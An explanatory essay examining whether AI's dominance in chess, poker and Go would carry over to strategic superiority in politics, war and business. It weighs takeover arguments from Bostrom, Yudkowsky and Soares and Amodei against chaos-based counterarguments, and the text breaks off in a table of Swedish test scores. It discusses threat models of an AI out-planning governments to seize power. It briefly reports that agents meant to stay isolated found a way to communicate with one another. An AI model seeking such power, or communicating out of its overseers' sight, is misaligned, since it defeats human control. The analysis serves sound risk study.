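# Whether AI could outmanoeuvre humans strategically as it already outplays them in games

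## What the question is and how games differ from politics and markets

Computer programs have played chess better than any human since the mid-2000s, and an ordinary phone can now run one that beats the world champion. In 2009, a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player since 2011, answered "No, no chance" when the podcaster Joe Rogan asked whether he could beat his phone at its highest level (Onmanorama, 2025).

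No government would let that phone run its foreign ministry, though ministries do use artificial intelligence (AI). *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists speechwriting, detecting early signs of conflict and simulating negotiations among the current uses. But people still make the decisions. The US State Department has an internal chatbot with about 58,000 users, yet the department's acting chief data and AI officer, Amy Ritualo, said in April 2026 that it would not let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) make foreign policy choices, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). Agents might test a policy for weaknesses, but officials would still choose it.

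This caution may mean that officials are slow to trust a machine that would do their job better than they do, or that the skills that win at chess count for much less in foreign policy.

Some writers infer from AI's record in games that a sufficiently capable AI would also out-plan people in diplomacy, war and business. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why AI’s Video Game Supremacy Matters for Managers*, a 2019 business school article, raised the question of whether mastery of strategy games means that AI could soon design and execute business strategy better than humans. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reject the idea that AI could seize power by playing "3-dimensional chess". The dispute is about transfer, which means carrying an ability over from one setting to a different one. The ability in question is strategic superiority,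 which means reliably reaching one's goals against opponents trying to prevent it, by choosing better plans and moves.

### Three claims inside one

The inference bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

One possible meaning is that, outside games, AI could choose better strategies than people. Researchers could test this fairly by giving an AI and a team of experienced planners the same goal, information and resources, and seeing which came closer to the goal over many attempts.

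Another possibility is that AI's strategic advantage could be large enough to defeat opponents who hold more resources, such as money, soldiers, legal authority or loyal allies. A general can plan better than the enemy and still lose to an army ten times as large. An edge in planning can make up for some shortage of resources, but how much may differ between a propaganda campaign and a tank battle.

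The last claim is that the advantage would hold against people who use AI themselves. A match between Carlsen alone and a phone doesn't test this claim if every player may consult a phone, and negotiators have begun to consult AI. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, as saying in November 2026 that one can ask an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make it reflect the Russian position better. An AI acting for itself would face opponents who use AI in this way. Its success would depend on how far ahead it was of their systems, and on whether the humans working with those systems improved the decisions or only slowed them down.

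Superior planning is necessary to beat richer or AI-assisted opponents, but it does not guarantee victory over either. An AI might out-plan every human team of its own size, AI-assisted or not, and still lack the resources to defeat a large state. An AI that could defeat a large state relying on human planners alone might lose its advantage as soon as that state bought a comparable system.

The three claims are only about ability. Whether an AI would want to compete with humans is a separate question about the goals it gets from training. The claims would matter even if no AI had ambitions of its own, because a government or company could use a superior AI planner against its rivals.

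### Basic concepts

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that specifies what a player will do in every possible situation. "Always play rock" is a strategy for rock-paper-scissors, but a bad one, because an opponent who notices it will play paper. Choosing a good strategy is different from carrying it out well. INSEAD Knowledge described how AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II from the AI laboratory DeepMind, could win with a flawed plan through speed and precision. It lost the one match in which it could see only a single window of the map at a time, as a human does. Wins that depend on speed and a wider view of the map are weak evidence of skill at planning.

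In a game of perfect information, such as chess, both players see everything relevant. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards the others cannot see. Noam Brown, who helped build a champion poker program, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that "most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information."

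A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a ten-dollar bet between friends. In a general-sum game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Suppose a homeowner will sell for anything above $300,000 and a buyer will pay up to $340,000. They compete over the price, but any price between those figures leaves both better off than no sale, so each has a reason to keep the other negotiating. Trust and reputation can be valuable here, but they have no value in the bet once the money has been staked.

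Horizon means how far ahead a plan or prediction reaches, in time or number of steps. A chess player who sees a forced checkmate in three moves has a horizon of three moves. A government deciding whether to build a nuclear power station needs a horizon of several decades.

Self-play is training in which a system improves by playing many games against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of the board game Go and random moves, and learned from each game what had led to a win or a loss. Because the copy improves at the same rate, the system always faces an equally strong opponent that exploits every new weakness.

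Programs of this kind do nothing outside the games they train on. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and can converse, reason and act through software tools. It can play poker, draft a treaty and price a product, usually without special training for any of these tasks, so it is the more plausible candidate for strategy outside games.

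Chess players express playing strength as an Elo rating, a number named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The gap between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When the ratings are equal, D is 0 and the formula gives 1/2. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the stronger player should score about 91 points, for example with 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Onmanorama put Carlsen at 2833 and the chess program Stockfish 13 at around 3550. Taken at face value, that gap of 717 points would leave Carlsen with fewer than two points in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because Elo ratings are comparable only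 among players who compete in the same pool, and chess programs play mostly against one another.

Elo ratings also treat skill as a single number, which assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. That assumption may fail outside chess. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when it does, the ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose A wins three-quarters of its games against B, B wins three-quarters against C, and C wins three-quarters against A. If A plays only B and B plays only A and C, A's rating will settle about 380 points above C's, which predicts that A would score 90% against C, when in fact C would win three games out of four. Similarly, a country's or company's success against one kind of rival may give a false picture of how it would do against a different kind.

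### Four contests compared

Chess and poker are bounded games, meaning they have fixed rules, a known set of moves and a clear winner, and can be replayed any number of times. The table compares them with a trade negotiation and a war.

| | Chess | Poker | Trade negotiation | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | In part: trade law exists, but governments can rewrite or ignore it | Few, and the sides break them |
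| Known moves | Yes, a short list each turn | Yes: fold, call or raise | No: either side can bring in a new issue | No: new weapons, allies and targets appear |
| Visible state | Everything | All but the cards | Offers are visible, true limits are not | Partly, and each side hides and deceives |
| Clear winner | Yes, or a draw | Yes, counted in chips | No: both can gain, or both lose | Sometimes; often in dispute for decades |
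| Free replay | Unlimited | Unlimited | None: each round changes the next | None |
| Number of players | 2 | 2 to about 10 | Two or more governments, plus industries, legislatures and third countries | Usually many states and armed groups |

Poker differs from chess mainly in its hidden cards, so AI's wins against poker professionals show that hidden information is not a barrier by itself. They don't show how AI would do when the other features are missing too, as nearly all of them are in the two right-hand columns.

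Fixed rules and a known list of moves let a game program compute exactly what follows from each choice. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that the famous results all came "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A clear winner also provides a score for training to maximise. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero received plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. A trade ministry has no such score until someone decides how much a lower tariff on steel is worth against fishing rights or the goodwill of an ally, and officials of the same government may disagree about that. Games can also be replayed as often as needed, so a program can learn by playing against itself, whereas nobody can fight the same war a million times to find out which opening works.

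The number of players also changes the problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, there is always a strategy that secures a certain average result whatever the opponent does, so a program can aim for that strategy without understanding the opponent. With three or more players, the others can combine against the leader, and the outcome then depends heavily on what the players think of one another. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of LLMs reasoning about an international conflict, describes geopolitical crises as involving many state and non-state actors with conflicting incentives, knock-on effects and rapidly shifting information.

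Markets fall between the two halves of the table. A stock exchange has fixed rules, a few types of order and a clear measure of success in profit. But thousands of traders take part without revealing their intentions. A program can practise on old price records, but those records don't show how other traders would have reacted to its orders. Politics also includes some narrow, well-defined tasks, such as counting votes for a bill or routing supplies to a front. An AI's advantage at chess might carry over easily to those tasks but hardly at all to deciding whether to go to war.

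### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has tested an AI against a government, so the evidence comes from settings that share only some features of politics.

Games give the most exact results. At best they show that AI chooses better strategies than people when the rules, moves and score are all given, and that in games with several players its advantage survives bargaining and shifting alliances. LLMs are harder to test because well-known games appear in their training text, so a model may be repeating what it has read. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by generating 50 new two-player card games with betting and hidden information, and had twelve LLMs play more than 40,000 matches. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game overall and 5.6 on the eight hardest games, and the strongest models led most where the best move depended on how the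 rest of the deal would unfold. The models' ranking on the card games also predicted their results on six other games, including a market and a negotiation, better than a ranking of general ability did. This is real evidence of transfer, but only between bounded games. The models played one another rather than people, and the market and the negotiation ran on the same software as the card games.

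Chess handicap games, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, measure how much material an advantage in skill can replace. The nearest counterpart outside games is war between unequal sides. Together, handicap games and such wars could show that the side with fewer resources can win through better strategy, and roughly how often. They cannot show how large AI's advantage in planning a war would be, because humans planned for both sides in past wars.

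Simulated crises and wargames include open-ended moves and political stakes. They can show what an AI tends to do in a crisis, such as whether it escalates. Judging whether it chose well is much harder, because there is no real outcome to compare its choices with. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* also notes that existing tests either reduce the number of actors, often to two, or turn the crisis into a fixed set of predictions.

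Forecasting tournaments score predictions against real outcomes, so they can show whether AI predicts elections, wars or prices as well as the best human forecasters. A strategist, however, needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. When a government imposes sanctions, nobody learns what would have happened without them, so the forecast for that alternative can't be scored.

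Experiments in persuasion and bargaining test AI on real people, who can distrust it or walk away. AI succeeds in them if it changes more minds, or gets better terms, than a human in the same role. Most of these encounters are short and have little at stake, whereas diplomats deal with the same counterparts for years.

Business and financial markets come closest to testing the full claim, because real money is at stake and competitors use AI too. Profits against such competitors, over a period long enough to rule out luck, would be strong evidence that an advantage can survive when the other side also has AI. Tests that imitate business provide much weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes the existing ones as mostly limited to a single decision-maker or a few variables, without the divided information and layers of management of a real company. The studies it reviews found that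 leading models could write a coherent business strategy but, even in these simplified settings, struggled to adapt it when competitors responded.

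## The argument that superiority in games would carry over

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* lists them as improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Strategizing is the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) breaks it down into strategic planning, forecasting, and analysis that improves the odds of reaching such goals.

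Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the strategizing superpower would therefore out-plan every government and company by definition. Whether anyone could build one is an open question. Bostrom thought someone could, but not because of chess. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the guide to the opening chapter, Bostrom observes in the book that board games proved easy for AI, although people had thought them intellectually demanding, while identifying objects proved hard. If a task's difficulty for humans is such a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, a program that beats the world chess champion may still be far from negotiating a ceasefire.

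Later writers lean more on games. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith counts AI's success at game-playing among the signs that human cognitive abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compare a future AI with the chess program Stockfish. Put together from these writers, the argument has five premises:

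1. In games, AI is so much stronger than people that they can predict its victory without being able to predict its moves.
2. Machines have advantages over human planners that would help outside games too, such as speed and the ability to run many copies.
3. An AI with enough of these advantages would get its way against the best groups of humans.
4. Occasional mistakes would not cancel its advantage.
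5. AI systems are becoming general enough to use their advantages outside games.

If all five are true, a sufficiently capable AI would have strategic superiority in politics, war and business.

### Premise 1: the winner is predictable even when the moves are not

Someone playing Stockfish can easily predict who will win but can't predict Stockfish's moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to AIs acting in the real world. They write that the smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

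The comparison with games is a good answer to people who won't believe that an AI could defeat a government until they hear exactly how. Someone playing the chess program Stockfish can't say in advance how they will lose either, but they can be confident that they will, because chess programs have been beating the best humans for about two decades under the same rules. No AI has a record like that in diplomacy or war. The comparison illustrates what it would be like to face a much stronger strategist, but it doesn't show whether AI will become one.

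Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains what a person must know to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but expects to arrive because the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city. We know the equivalent of all three about Stockfish, but the two sides disagree about how well an AI could plan in politics and how well it would know the domain. The drive also has no opponent, and in the essay's other example, a game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, the opponent must keep to the rules of chess.

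Chess programs also win largely by methods that human players recognise. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Experts can follow most of its moves. The program controls the centre and protects its king as human players do, only more effectively and consistently. The essay concludes that a superintelligent AI's advice on running a factory would probably look familiar too.

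A commenter replied that chess is part of a trend in which AI's advantage over humans grows as games get richer. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect program can only draw against a careful child. Chess programs easily beat everyone, but mostly with familiar ideas. The best Go programs play more strangely, and *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Paul Scharre, 2023) reports that experts have called AlphaGo's style "alien". If the trend holds, the advantage should be larger still in politics, which is richer than any game. That is a reasonable guess, but all three games have clear winners and unlimited replays. Politics has neither, so the trend may not continue that far.

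### Premise 2: the advantages would help outside games

The proposed advantages are speed, copying, memory, breadth of knowledge and freedom from fatigue.

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that matching one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. At a billion operations a second, that makes a million spikes a second, or 10,000 times the rate of a neuron. This is an estimate of what physics allows, not a forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world may hold it back. At 100 times human speed, a day's analysis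 would take about a quarter of an hour. That would greatly help a general under attack, but would be less useful to a diplomat who must wait three weeks for a parliament to vote.

The ability to copy an AI could matter more. Once a company has trained a model, Amodei writes, it could use the same computers to run millions of instances, which could work separately or together. A government that wants a thousand more good analysts has to find and train them, and some may prove disloyal. Copies of an AI could share memories and, according to *Superintelligence 5*, another guide to Bostrom's book, might also share goals. AI agents may also begin to coordinate without instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2026 that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

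But more minds don't always help. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Many strategic problems, such as studying the politics of fifty countries, are easy to divide, but deciding what to do about all fifty at once is harder to share out. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may agree on a bad plan.

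Greater memory and broader knowledge reduce the need to divide problems among specialists. A ministry planning sanctions needs economists, lawyers, shipping experts and people who know the target country, and much information is lost as it passes between them. Amodei imagines a single model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a model could detect that a legal detail in one report undermines an economic assumption in another.

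An AI doesn't tire, so its attention doesn't lapse late at night or in the fifth week of a crisis. Games provide some evidence that this consistency is valuable. Scharre, a defence analyst, found that AI players make few careless blunders and keep track of parts of the game where nothing is happening yet. After losing to AlphaStar, the StarCraft II professional Grzegorz Komincz realised "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes", and generals and negotiators also rely on their opponents' mistakes.

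LLMs already have several of these advantages. They write faster than people, cover more subjects and can run in thousands of copies. Yet in the studies that *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* reviewed, leading models had trouble adapting a business strategy when competitors responded. Bostrom's own classification suggests why. It separates speed and numbers from quality, which means the ability to do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. A system with poor judgement that runs faster and in more copies produces more bad plans sooner.

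### Premise 3: better strategists would get their way

Amodei calls an AI adviser on geopolitical strategy a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany in the nineteenth century. He expects powerful AI to make diplomacy, military strategy and economic strategy substantially more effective. He writes that if one country had such AI and others had no equivalent, they would be "outsmarted at every turn", as in a war between humans and mice.

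*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, restates his claim as the proposition that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead big enough for world domination. It objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, so the proposition doesn't specify how much intelligence would be sufficient.

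The forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a more practical threshold. It calls AI agents "strategically superhuman" if they outdo even the most capable human groups, not just brilliant individuals, at strategic action in the real world. The agents would have to outdo teams led by world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen at predicting people, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting their plans.

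Readers of the essay disagreed about whether this threshold measures skill alone or resources as well. One imagined a small agent on a laptop with little money, which could reason well and still achieve nothing. The reply was that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because the definition concerns what an agent can do in its particular situation. An AI sealed inside a simulation would have no strategic power, however clever it was.

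The argument depends on whether "strategically superhuman" refers to skill alone or to skill and resources together. If resources count, a strategically superhuman agent is dangerous almost by definition, since it has both the skill and the means to outdo its strongest opponents. But games can't show that such an agent is coming, because they usually give both sides equal pieces. If only skill counts, games are relevant evidence, but a superhuman agent could still lose to an opponent with more resources. Anyone who uses the skill meaning when citing Stockfish and the resource meaning when predicting the outcome must also show that skill can make up for missing resources, as chess players test when they give away a piece, or can acquire them.

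Yudkowsky and Soares believe that skill can be used to acquire resources. They argue that small intellectual advantages can compound extremely quickly into large practical ones, as when Spanish conquistadors came to dominate much larger populations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower its rivals as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. But the conquistadors also had steel, horses, local allies and the help of smallpox, so their success is weak evidence of what better planning can do by itself.

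Bostrom himself uses humanity as the precedent. He argues that minds slightly better than other animals' let people pass on knowledge and take over the planet, so much better minds should bring extreme power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom likens the difference between AI and humans to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse. One participant in the reading group for *Superintelligence 8* added that people 20,000 years ago had far less power than people today, and attributed the difference to accumulated culture rather than intelligence. This objection is weaker against LLMs, which start by learning from a large part of the written record.

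If governments plan with the help of AI, the best human groups will be harder to beat, which raises the threshold for being strategically superhuman. That threshold might stay ahead of AI agents indefinitely. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* accepts this possibility, but expects AI agents to be able to use many of the same aids. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that AIs only slightly less intelligent than the leading AI may be able to resist it, because a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power. Amodei agrees that defence would require comparably powerful AI, but worries that whoever is ahead could use their system to build the next one and extend their lead.

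In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Jakub Kraus (2025) similarly points out that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents that might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side. Kraus thinks this may be easier than they suppose and might not have to work perfectly. The premise is therefore most plausible for an AI well ahead of every other AI, or one that the others choose to help.

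### Premise 4: it would not have to be perfect

The chess engine Stockfish makes errors that a beginner can see. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a fortress, a position in which the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through. A person can easily see that the game is a draw, because White's extra pieces have nowhere useful to go. Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the draw that comes after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

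Stockfish still has an Elo rating over 800 points above the highest any human has achieved. The essay concludes from this that an AI could fail at some simple tasks and still win a fight for control of the future. A commenter explained that the flaw remains because fortresses are rare, and detecting them has not added enough strength in test games to justify the extra complexity.

An AI that fails at something easy can still be dangerous if its opponents can't exploit the failure. Players can rarely force Stockfish into a fortress, but in other games people have found weaknesses and targeted them. Scharre describes how poker professionals discovered situations that the program Libratus handled badly, which its developers then fixed overnight. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's program played poorly with a bad team that the audience had picked for it, sticking to familiar tactics that no longer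 suited its characters. An enemy in war would look for such weaknesses, and could introduce situations that no one had trained the AI for.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, another forum essay, argues that an AI would need to be only slightly more consistent than people at making decisions. It illustrates this with approximate Dota 2 ratings. Each 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning, and the best players are about 12,000 points above average, so their odds of beating an average player are 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

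The arithmetic is right, but an eight-step advantage is enormous, and a one-step advantage gives odds of only 3 to 1. A slight edge becomes decisive over many contests. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of equally important, independent contests, and whoever wins most of them prevails. The AI prevails about 57% of the time with three contests, about 84% with 101, and about 99.9% with 1,001. A trading firm may get a thousand such contests in a morning, but a government deciding whether to invade a neighbour gets one, and a bad result can leave it unable to try again.

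### Premise 5: the ability is general

The chess program Stockfish can't use its skill at chess to negotiate or do anything else. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, couldn't even play checkers. Internet of Bugs makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, arguing that the AIs that beat all humans at chess are specialised programs, not chatbots. An older essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, noted that computers had mastered chess without "understanding", and that great progress in narrow areas had brought very little progress in general intelligence.

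Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that generality comes in degrees. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo also broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. They explain generality by comparing two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can also drive to places she has never been. They concede that no mature formal theory of generality exists, so nobody can yet measure how much of a system's skill is general, like Beth's.

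*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* defines intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards a goal, which covers both chess and diplomacy. The stock market predicts share prices, and Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate. The paper compares intelligence to engines, which include both rocket engines and hamster wheels. Improving a hamster wheel wouldn't enable it to reach orbit, and a system that can predict or steer in one domain may likewise not be able to do so in another.

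The stronger reply is that the AI systems now in question are LLMs, which are already general. Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's LLMs in form, and reports that with more computing power and training, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill. If strategy is one of those skills, it should improve too.

Appealing to LLMs answers the objection that Stockfish is too narrow, but LLMs lack the record of winning that made Stockfish persuasive. An LLM can win at chess by running Stockfish as a tool, but it has no equivalent program to run for diplomacy. The best sign so far that breadth and strategic skill go together in LLMs is the GENSTRAT experiment with unfamiliar card games, but its models played only one another.

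Amodei's trend also covers only skills that researchers can measure, and some parts of strategy are easier to measure than others. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone can score predictions objectively against what happened, whereas steering depends on where one wants to go. A developer can train a model on thousands of past elections and reward it for accurate probabilities, but a treaty has no agreed score to train on, and its results may take ten years to appear. Forecasting is therefore the part of strategy where LLMs are most likely to overtake people first, though Barak and Edelman reply that the world limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

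## The argument that the real world blunts strategic skill

Barak and Edelman begin their 2022 essay by observing that a ten-dollar calculator does arithmetic better than any human, yet nobody worries that calculators will take over the world. They grant that game-playing AI gives more reason for concern, partly because even its developers don't fully understand how it chooses its moves. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that a single AI system will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, but they doubt it would have much of an advantage in long-term strategy. On the forum LessWrong, they added that these views are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

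### Why a longer horizon could shrink the advantage

Barak and Edelman divide goals into short-term and long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can check a design's strength and cost before anyone builds it. Winning a chess game and picking shares to maximise next week's return are also short-term goals. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Long-term goals usually also involve many people, whose reactions are hard to foresee.

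Barak and Edelman's central claim is that greater skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one looks. A large computer simulation predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but for a day three months away, the best available forecast is the historical average for that date, which anyone can look up. They expect business and politics to follow the same pattern. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts). He advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those on which even sophisticated models do no better than chance, and to work on the ones in between. If AI's advantage is also greatest on these middle questions, AI would be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

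In this argument, "3-dimensional chess" means a plan whose value depends on a long, branching tree of moves and countermoves. A chess program may give up its queen because it has an answer to every reply. A company with a plan like that would have to foresee the responses of competitors, customers and regulators, and one wrong prediction early on could make all the later steps useless. If a plan depends on ten predictions and each has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has about a 35% chance of working.

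This arithmetic can also favour a better planner. An AI that was right 95% of the time at each step would succeed with 60% of its ten-step plans, and its relative advantage would grow with the length of the plan. Long plans favour the simple rule only if unforeseeable events prevent anyone from doing much better than 90% at each step. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on this being true of politics and business, which evidence about weather alone can't establish.

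*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, proposes two corrections. First, calendar time is a poor measure of horizon, because some systems become unpredictable much faster than others. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can predict a pinball's path for ten seconds. Second, even where detailed prediction fails, discovering the best rules of thumb may take a lot of skill. Extra intelligence then brings smaller gains, but not necessarily zero.

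### The mathematics of unpredictability

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. They are responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined a mind that knew the position of everything in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future. A real mind would know the positions only approximately, so its forecasts of a chaotic system would be useful only for a limited time.

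To see how limited, suppose a forecaster measures the present with a small error ε, and the error grows at a constant rate λ. After time t it has become ε × e^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the planner can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the useful horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring a thousand times more accurately then adds ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, to the horizon, and measuring a million times more accurately adds about 40. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They note that short-range weather forecasts have improved at a steady pace, and guess that this is because computing power grows exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder. Beyond about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere still do worse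 than historical averages.

Heninger (2023) works through a smaller example in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the others. Because the disks are curved, two balls on slightly different paths hit the surface at slightly different angles and leave in different directions. By the next disk, the gap between the paths has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, grows to 5^12 × 10^(−10) metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after twelve bounces. That is enough for one ball to hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it. According to quantum mechanics, nobody can fix the starting position more precisely than the width of an atom without making the ball's speed less certain, so even a superintelligence could not predict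 the ball's path beyond twelve bounces.

By the same formula, a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets you predict about three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine more.

Nobody has measured λ for diplomacy. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that they don't mean "chaotic" in the full technical sense, and AI Impacts says only that markets are probably chaotic to some extent. There is stronger evidence of chaos in the nervous system, where single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, with errors multiplying in under a second. Heninger and Johnson infer that a superintelligence might struggle to control a person precisely over a long period, since it couldn't predict every response. But people are also predictable in many ways that matter to a strategist. For example, most employees come to work on Monday, and most voters support the party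 they supported last time.

Even in a fully chaotic system, the formula limits only detailed predictions. No one can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Much of strategy relies on such regularities. A government planning its pension system needs to know roughly how many people will be alive in thirty years, not who they will be.

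### Planning without long forecasts

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that this argument seems to prove too much. Humans build companies and win wars in the same unpredictable world, so chaos can't make planning useless. It could protect humans from a better planner only if they had already found nearly all the regularities that anyone could use, and the paper argues that there is no good reason to assume they have. Continued scientific progress suggests that they haven't, though a new regularity in chemistry may be of little use to someone trying to split an alliance.

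A planner who keeps correcting course can also do without long forecasts. AI Impacts gives the example of controlling the weather, which people can do in part by seeding clouds. Because small errors keep growing, they have to adjust the inputs every day. Suppose again that errors double every two days. A 20-day plan based on a single measurement would end with an error about a thousand times larger than at the start. If the planner measures again every morning, each day starts with the original error, which grows by only 41% before the next measurement.

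In such a contest, whoever observes, decides and acts fastest has the advantage, and speed is AI's clearest strength. Adjusting a plan along the way works only if mistakes are easy to undo, as they are for a shop that can change its prices every hour. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger for large, irreversible decisions than for long campaigns of many small ones.

Another answer to unpredictability is to avoid it. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it safely, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. A reader of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* concluded instead that control usually means avoiding such situations. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly suggests that a well-designed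 AI would produce plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

Sometimes a planner can make an unpredictable system predictable. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* mentions the double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, which swings chaotically but stays upright if a motor vibrates it fast enough. Contracts and treaties can similarly make people's behaviour more predictable. An airline can't predict the price of fuel in two years, but it can sign a contract now that fixes the price. This takes resources, though. The airline needs money and a seller who trusts it, and a state may need an army to hold an alliance together.

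### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman also look for their pattern in human careers. If intelligence helps less with long-term decisions, the people who make them should not be the ones with the highest test scores. The data come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) and cover Swedish men who took a cognitive test on entering military service. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

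| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
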